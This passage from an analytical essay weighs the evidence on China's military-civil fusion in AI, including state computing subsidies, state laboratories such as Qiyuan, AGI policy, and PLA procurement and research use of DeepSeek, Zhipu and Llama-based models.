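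Cities also give companies vouchers toward the cost of computing. Hangzhou's program offered up to 250 million yuan a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*. In March 2025 Shenzhen distributed nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers to more than 40 companies. Shanghai followed that July with a program worth 6 billion yuan, which can cover a company's entire rental bill. Nye and Sun point out that the eligible fields, such as chips, robotics and AI for science, match the leadership's priorities.

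Nye and Sun think this dependence has led technology companies to practice "proactive alignment", fitting their plans to the state's priorities before being told to. They also write that the Party-state is "monopolizing critical computational resources", but by their own figures, Alibaba has committed 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, more than sixty times the value of Shanghai's computing vouchers. The state pays for computing in other ways too, but a private company could not spend on that scale if the state had a monopoly.

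It is also hard to tell alignment from ordinary self-interest. Alibaba announced its spending a week after Xi met with technology executives in February 2025, but this was also a month after R1's release, and Alibaba's managers later said they could not install servers fast enough to keep up with orders. The AI company Zhipu trained new models entirely on Huawei chips, which Nye and Sun count as alignment, but the US government had put Zhipu on an export blacklist a year earlier.

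Analysts have interpreted DeepSeek's early avoidance of foreign investment in opposite ways. Nye and Sun treat its refusal of foreign venture capital as a sign that it was in line with Beijing's wishes. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, describes DeepSeek as avoiding all outside money, including the state's, to protect its global ambitions from Beijing, then turning to state-backed investors because it was short of computing power. The article, written before the June deal, predicted that a state AI fund would lead it, but the fund put in just 1 billion yuan. Still, scarcity explains the later funding better. According to Zhidongxi's summary, DeepSeek doubled the target for its second round partway through because the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising and it wanted protection against an AI bubble.

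Nye and Sun are more convincing about punishment, since a few cases are enough to show executives what Beijing will tolerate. After Didi listed in New York in 2021, regulators fined it 8 billion yuan. Alibaba paid 18.2 billion yuan in the same crackdown. Meta bought the AI startup Manus for $2 billion, and in April 2026 Chinese regulators ordered the companies to undo the deal.

The state also directly controls the political content of AI products, for reasons of domestic power rather than military need. Brazil found that DeepSeek's online chatbot censored its answers about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) argues that foreign users import this control when they adopt Chinese models.

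Samantha Hoffman, writing in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief Volume 26, Issue 15* (2026), examined a draft revision of the law on national defense mobilization that would add to the state's powers in wartime. Existing duties to stockpile goods and supply them to the state first would also cover data and software. The revision would also promote common technical standards for military and civilian use. This comes closer to legal compulsion than the laws American officials invoked in 2019 and 2020, but it was still a draft, and the state does not use mobilization in its day-to-day dealings with AI companies.

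### Qiyuan Lab

The state can direct its own laboratories without having to persuade them. Brazil's second article, the Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*, describes Qiyuan Lab in Beijing, which is under both civilian and military direction. Liao Xiangke, a PLA major general and machine learning expert, leads the lab and also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

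Qiyuan reports a staff of 1,000 to 2,000. It trains doctoral students with the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of seven universities with close ties to the defense industry, and draws on more than 50 supervisors from Tsinghua University and elsewhere. In 2021 researchers from Qiyuan, Tsinghua and the PLA's Academy of Military Science published a joint study of how America runs its national laboratories.

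Brazil thought Qiyuan was probably the Chinese laboratory most focused on brain-computer interfaces, which use signals from the nervous system to control machines or monitor people. He relied mainly on job advertisements, which since 2023 had sought specialists in brain imaging and someone to run an animal-testing facility. But Liao said in November 2024 that the lab's main focus was large language models. Job advertisements are better evidence of what a laboratory wants to start doing than of what most of its staff already do.

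Brazil also noticed that hardly any current employees mention the lab on a professional networking site, and he inferred that some of their work may be sensitive. This is plausible, but he did not identify a weapon, a PLA contract or a piece of software in military use. The best evidence of military ties is Liao's two jobs, because they mean that a serving general already knows what Qiyuan's researchers have found. A private company's research, by contrast, has to reach the PLA through a sale, a partnership or a demand from officials.

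Brazil placed Qiyuan in a wider network of government-funded laboratories, including Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, which the provincial government set up with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. These laboratories compete hard for scientists trained abroad. Zhejiang Lab advertised salaries of 1.5 million yuan in 2024, and Pengcheng Laboratory offered some senior scholars 3 million yuan for research and a 1 million yuan relocation bonus. Brazil wrote that Zhejiang Lab "may be connected" to DeepSeek, but he showed only that both are in Hangzhou and have links to the same university. We can infer little about the private companies that build most of China's leading models from the fact that a general runs one state laboratory.

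### AI+ or general AI?

China Brief's writers disagree about the direction in which Beijing is steering companies. One of them, Hope, emphasized the spread of AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council issued its main policy document on AI+, with six priority areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. The goal is for China to have an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035.

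Hope saw the long history of the AI+ label as typical of how China makes policy. Local officials ran trials for years, on everything from traffic lights to health care, before the central government adopted it. His account is persuasive, except that the earliest use he found was in a plan from the central planning agency, so the central government suggested the idea before local officials experimented with it. He wrote that the next five-year plan could be the first to include AI+ as a major initiative.

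Hope reported that experts thought current AI+ efforts "superficial", though the word came from one professor at Zhejiang University. Other observers pointed to local governments' lack of money, weak venture capital, and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing businesses. By then local governments were already using DeepSeek's models, the subject of an article in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief Volume 25 Issue 6* (2025), but installing a chatbot in a government office is much easier than reorganizing a factory around AI.

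Ten days after Hope's article, Johnson (2025) argued in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that this picture was incomplete. He thought Beijing was pursuing AGI and the spread of AI together, as a "single, state-directed project". The state would build computing centers, fund research and set standards, and companies such as Alibaba would turn breakthroughs into products.

His local evidence is good. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from UCLA. In May 2023 the city published measures calling for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals in several branches of the field. These documents openly use the Chinese term for AGI.

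At the national level, Johnson had to infer much more. He conceded that Xi did not use the term in a 2018 speech on AI, but thought the speech presupposed the ambition. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for "general large models and industry-specific large models". "General" there most naturally means not specific to one industry, which is far short of human breadth. None of the phrases that Johnson quoted from the August 2025 document mentions AGI, so his claim that the State Council had "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark relies largely on his own interpretation.

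The new five-year plan is the first major national policy document to mention AGI, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). This gives Johnson better evidence than he had for his view of where policy was heading, but it also means he was early in calling AGI an explicit national goal in 2025.

Outside analysts have mostly seen a different emphasis. The newsletter AI Safety in China, in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, called the mention notable but "careful and brief", and found that the plan's content on development largely repeats AI+, often nearly word for word. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". *Two Loops* (2026), from the congressional commission USCC, described a China organized around open development and rapid deployment, in contrast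 to the American laboratories' bet on computing-heavy frontier models. China Brief's own coverage is consistent with this. In the July issue, Cheung and Shijie Wang reported that Xi, in a speech at an AI conference in July 2026, spoke repeatedly of AI+ and stressed putting AI into robots and other physical products.

Johnson could reply that Beijing does not need to choose, since wide use of AI pays for research and research improves the products. This is a fair point, and it makes his claim about ambition hard to refute. His claim that the effort is "state-directed" is weaker. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would concentrate on AGI, a month before Beijing's city measures, and Liang was still telling investors the same thing in May 2026. DeepSeek now hopes to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, and Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a stock listing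 on it, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build AGI with official encouragement, but there is little evidence that the state gave them the goal.

### China's position in late 2026

China has already passed one of the plan's 2030 targets, a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, assuming that the industry ministry counts the industry as the planners did. The ministry expected the core industry to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Home to Over 6,000 AI Firms in 2025* (2026).

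China has not reached technical leadership in AI. In March 2026, Chinese developers had seven of the world's 28 best language models on one index that Caixin cited. As of December, the strongest public models still come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though they lead among models that anyone can download. This gap could close before 2030, but the leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

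Computing power may be the harder problem. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, describes Chinese companies as catching up through their own innovations while export controls keep computing scarce. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have tightened export controls on advanced chipmaking technology, and the Dutch company ASML has restricted sales to China of its high-end lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. These restrictions make it harder for China to produce its own substitutes for the American chips it cannot buy.

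## What reaches the military

Official plans and company ties do not show how much civilian AI the PLA actually has. The public evidence consists mostly of research papers, patents and procurement notices, with much less on what soldiers use.

### Research papers

Chinese researchers built ChatBIT, a language model for military work, on Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) identified the researchers as members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They started with Llama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and adapted it to discuss military topics and analyze open-source intelligence (information from public sources). They described the results in a Chinese defense journal in March 2024.

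The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot also built on Llama-13B. ChatBIT scored higher on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. In one of their examples, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. In another, ChatBIT gave a more detailed explanation of a Chinese method for evaluating weapons. The researchers concluded that ChatBIT was ready for military question answering, situational analysis and operational support.

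Such a test is weak evidence for that conclusion. A model trained on military material should beat a general chatbot of the same size at military questions, and matching a reference answer is very different from helping an officer in the field. Llama-13B was also a year old when the paper came out, and Meta had released several newer versions by the time Cheung wrote.

Cheung named no unit that used ChatBIT, and his wording is sometimes stronger than his evidence. In one heading he wrote that Llama-based models were "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but in the text below it he described police in the city of Yueqing who were still studying the idea and a simulation run by engineers at AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker. Llama 2 helped choose how to jam enemy radar in that simulation, and the engineers' scores improved by 25–31%.

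A paper like this shows that someone with a military employer tried something and thought it worth publishing. Published papers could easily overstate some uses, because researchers have careers to advance, and miss others completely, because the PLA would probably keep quiet about a system it relied on. Occasionally a contract follows. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study on using AI to direct weapons in automated "kill webs" at sea. Six days later, the PLA announced that the university had won a contract to develop the idea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. The contract is much better evidence than the study alone, but it doesn't show that the PLA has a working kill web.

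Llama's license forbids military use. Cheung called such terms "paper tigers", and he was right that they do little to stop a foreign army, because Meta cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

ChatBIT's developers needed neither an American partner nor a Chinese company, so the model does not quite fit Kania's warning about business ties. The same is true of a newer practice, distillation, in which developers train smaller models on the outputs of other models. Chinese military researchers had done this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*. The story drew on more than 80 papers and patents, some of them collected by the Jamestown Foundation, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).

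One of those papers came from PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wrote that they could not use commercial models directly on classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries for use on military networks, according to a Reuters report in The Citizen, *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. This seems closer to real use than ChatBIT, because the researchers work for the kind of unit that would want the tool. But the civilian AI was American in both cases, so neither is much evidence of whether fusion works inside China.

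### DeepSeek in the procurement notices

Procurement notices are better evidence than papers because a buyer has to commit money. The article most often cited on the subject is *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), which China Brief published in October 2025. Cheung and Lau searched the PLA's procurement platform and found "dozens" of documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts.

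Cheung and Lau gave no exact count and did not explain how they searched, so nobody can repeat the search or work out what "most" means. They acknowledged that the number was small, since the platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. Most of those presumably have nothing to do with AI, so the tiny share matters less than it seems, but a few dozen notices is still a small sample.

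Reuters saw the article before publication and could not verify all of the tenders. Its own search found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to its story *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, published by NDTV. This smaller sample supports the article's basic finding.

The main example of what the PLA was buying comes from Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company that won one of the largest contracts. Cheung and Lau wrote that its defense contracts were worth tens of millions of yuan and were all for AI hardware, which runs mainly on Huawei chips. The company was selling computers on which the PLA could run a model that anyone can download for free. Cheung and Lau inferred that the PLA's traditional suppliers could not meet the demand. They may be right, but a state-owned company can also lose a contract because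 it charges more or does not bid.

Such a sale requires no help from DeepSeek. But the State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, as quoted by CTech. That would be a much closer relationship than the notices show, and the procurement evidence neither confirms nor rules it out. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters' questions.

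Cheung and Lau were at their best on the argument within the PLA about whether DeepSeek is any good. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology and AVIC praised its low computing needs and thought it could help with electronic warfare. One paper described it as small enough to run on drones. But experts at the army's artillery and air defense academy thought R1 was far too big for small unmanned platforms. They preferred V3 as the "more compact" version, although the two are the same size. They also warned that V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained of uneven response times, results they could not reproduce when networks were under stress, and tests with too few samples. Some worried about leaks and tampering.

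These doubts come from an organization that is still trying out the technology. Cheung and Lau acknowledged that adoption was "nascent" but ended by warning that military use of DeepSeek "poses a challenge to the world".

They found a similar picture in policing. Officers were testing DeepSeek for video surveillance and case analysis, but mostly used it to draft documents. (The source cited for that last point is a book from 2024, which came out before R1, so it cannot be the whole basis for the claim.)

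Patent applications give some detail about what Chinese institutions hope to build. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, applied to patent a way of using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to attack small, slow aircraft, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025). Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* covers patent applications for using generative AI to write intelligence reports and process satellite images. It says the PLA "very likely" used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, among others. That judgment is reasonable, but a patent application describes a design, and inventors do not have to show that anyone has adopted it.

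### Who wins the contracts?

A much larger study came from Georgetown University a month before Cheung and Lau's article. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a subset by hand. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, a broad definition that included virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing as well as language models and drones.

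The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership, but 11 of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Contracts won | Known value | Average contract |
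|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

(The number of state-owned enterprises comes from subtraction, and their number of contracts is an estimate from the total and average values.)

The "three-quarters" figure counts every supplier once, so a start-up with two small contracts counts as much as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned company that won 90. State-owned enterprises won about ten contracts each on average, and nontraditional vendors about three. Although most of the suppliers are nontraditional vendors, few rank near the top by number of contracts, and only one, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20.

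Nontraditional vendors won just under half of the contracts and about 26% of the known contract value, against 63% of the value for state-owned enterprises. These figures are all correct, but a writer could use them selectively to argue that private firms have transformed Chinese military procurement or that nothing has changed. Contract value seems the best guide to who supplies most of the PLA's AI, although about a quarter of the notices don't give one.

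The method also sharpens the contrast. McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company where they could identify one. This is sensible, but it turns CETC's many subsidiaries into one very large supplier. Had they counted each subsidiary separately, the list would have included more state-owned suppliers, with probably fewer of them at the top. They also did not classify the more than a thousand suppliers that won only one contract.

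A "nontraditional" vendor is not necessarily a civilian one. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as nontraditional, but a former deputy director of AVIC's aircraft design institute in Chengdu founded it, and two regional governments invested in it. Other vendors sell combat simulators, target recognition software and military drones. Many of these companies look more like small defense contractors than civilian AI firms that the PLA has attracted. Their presence is a real change in a sector that state conglomerates used to control, but it is not the change that fusion was meant to bring.

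Only five of the 338 have their headquarters in Zhejiang, home to Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other Hangzhou "dragons". The public notices suggest that the PLA bought little AI directly from companies based there in 2023 and 2024. They predate DeepSeek's R1, so this may have changed.

The universities fit the idea of fusion better, because they are civilian institutions doing applied military work, much as the 2017 plan called for. Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University, which is rated "low risk" in an Australian register of defense ties, won five.

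McFaul and colleagues excluded classified purchases, could not say whether their sample was representative, and thought it unclear whether fusion policy had caused the private sector's role. They took it as a sign of real competition that all three types of supplier won between 61% and 63% of their bids. This was a little too optimistic, because each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the calculation omits the many companies that came fourth or lower.

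The sums are also small. The contracts with known values came to $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars on its armed forces each year. The number of awards from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20% (the published figure is 16%). This is steady growth from a low base, and the figures exclude whatever the PLA buys in secret.

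### What gets delivered

An award notice records a promise to deliver something, and bids can contain false information. On February 8, 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that the company 100 Trust had submitted falsified materials in a bid. It banned 100 Trust from all military procurement for one year. The company had 266 employees and clearance for classified projects, and said that Xi had reviewed its products three times. Policy analyst Charles Sun described the case in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (The Diplomat, 2026).

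Sun argued that small private firms win contracts because they can adapt a free model quickly and have reason to show their loyalty to the state. He thought this speed also tempts them to exaggerate what they can do. That is plausible, but he reported only that the bid materials were false. He did not say which ones, whether the bid involved DeepSeek, or whether anything 100 Trust had already delivered failed to work. Sun himself noted that falsified bids are common in PLA procurement, and the discovery of this one suggests that somebody was checking.

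Sun also wrote that private firms were "doing most of the delivering". He relied on the Georgetown study and on Cheung and Lau, and gave their "dozens" of documents as "hundreds". Neither source measures delivery, and in the Georgetown data state-owned enterprises won most of the money. His warning that the volume of procurement is a poor guide to capability is sounder, but his own example of what private firms might offer is also a poor guide. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, against an estimated 48 hours for human planners. Those figures don't show whether the assessments were right.

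Requests for bids are a step further from delivery than contract awards. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish what came of the request. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which studied such requests from 2023 and 2024, found interest in systems that would process huge amounts of public information to support strategic decisions. It also said the PLA appeared ready to use AI to expand surveillance and to manipulate information, including with deepfakes. The study is a good guide to what officers want, and it draws on more technical detail than award notices contain.

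The clearest case of delivery in the Georgetown study is the TB-001, a drone that Sichuan Tengden sold to the PLA Rocket Force. The Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues called this one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied the PLA with a complete military system. The sale shows that a nontraditional vendor can get a major product into service, but it shows less about civilian AI, since the TB-001 is a combat drone and Tengden's founder came from the state arms industry.

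The best evidence of military use of language models is for non-combat work. In March 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in a range of non-combat roles, according to *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) by FDD, a Washington think tank. A senior official at AVIC's Shenyang design institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets, also said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. FDD treated the PLA's use as a success for military-civil fusion. That seems generous, because DeepSeek had released its models publicly and the PLA needed no special policy to download one.

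### The November 2026 House report

On November 20, 2026, two US House committees published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The report is mainly about the use of these models by American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash, according to the press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the material on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force in an annex.

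IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement records that the committees found:

- In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, where it could adapt them for its own use.
- In January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen.
- In a notice dated July 10 it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practice. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

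These records extend Cheung and Lau's findings by showing that the PLA was interested in commercial language models before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and that it did not settle on one supplier. The cyber range is also more clearly military than most of the earlier examples. But the committees again described what the PLA wanted to buy, and they did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. This distinction is easily lost, as in one automated news summary of the report headlined *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

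The committees' other finding, which may be more important, is that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company. In intelligence reports, that phrase usually means that a judgment is plausible but lacks enough corroboration. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The report has a classified annex, so they may know more than they published.

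The explanation could be ordinary, since an army that wants GLM on its office network has good reason to talk to its maker. But a leading AI company would still be dealing directly with the PLA, which no one has publicly shown DeepSeek doing. Most of the other evidence involves resellers, universities or free downloads.

Zhipu also releases models that anyone can download. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that the newest of these could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American maker had considered it too dangerous for general release. The PLA can run Zhipu's model on its own computers without contacting the company. It would need Zhipu only for extra help, such as adapting the model to military data or providing early access to the next one. The committees did not report that Zhipu had provided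 either.
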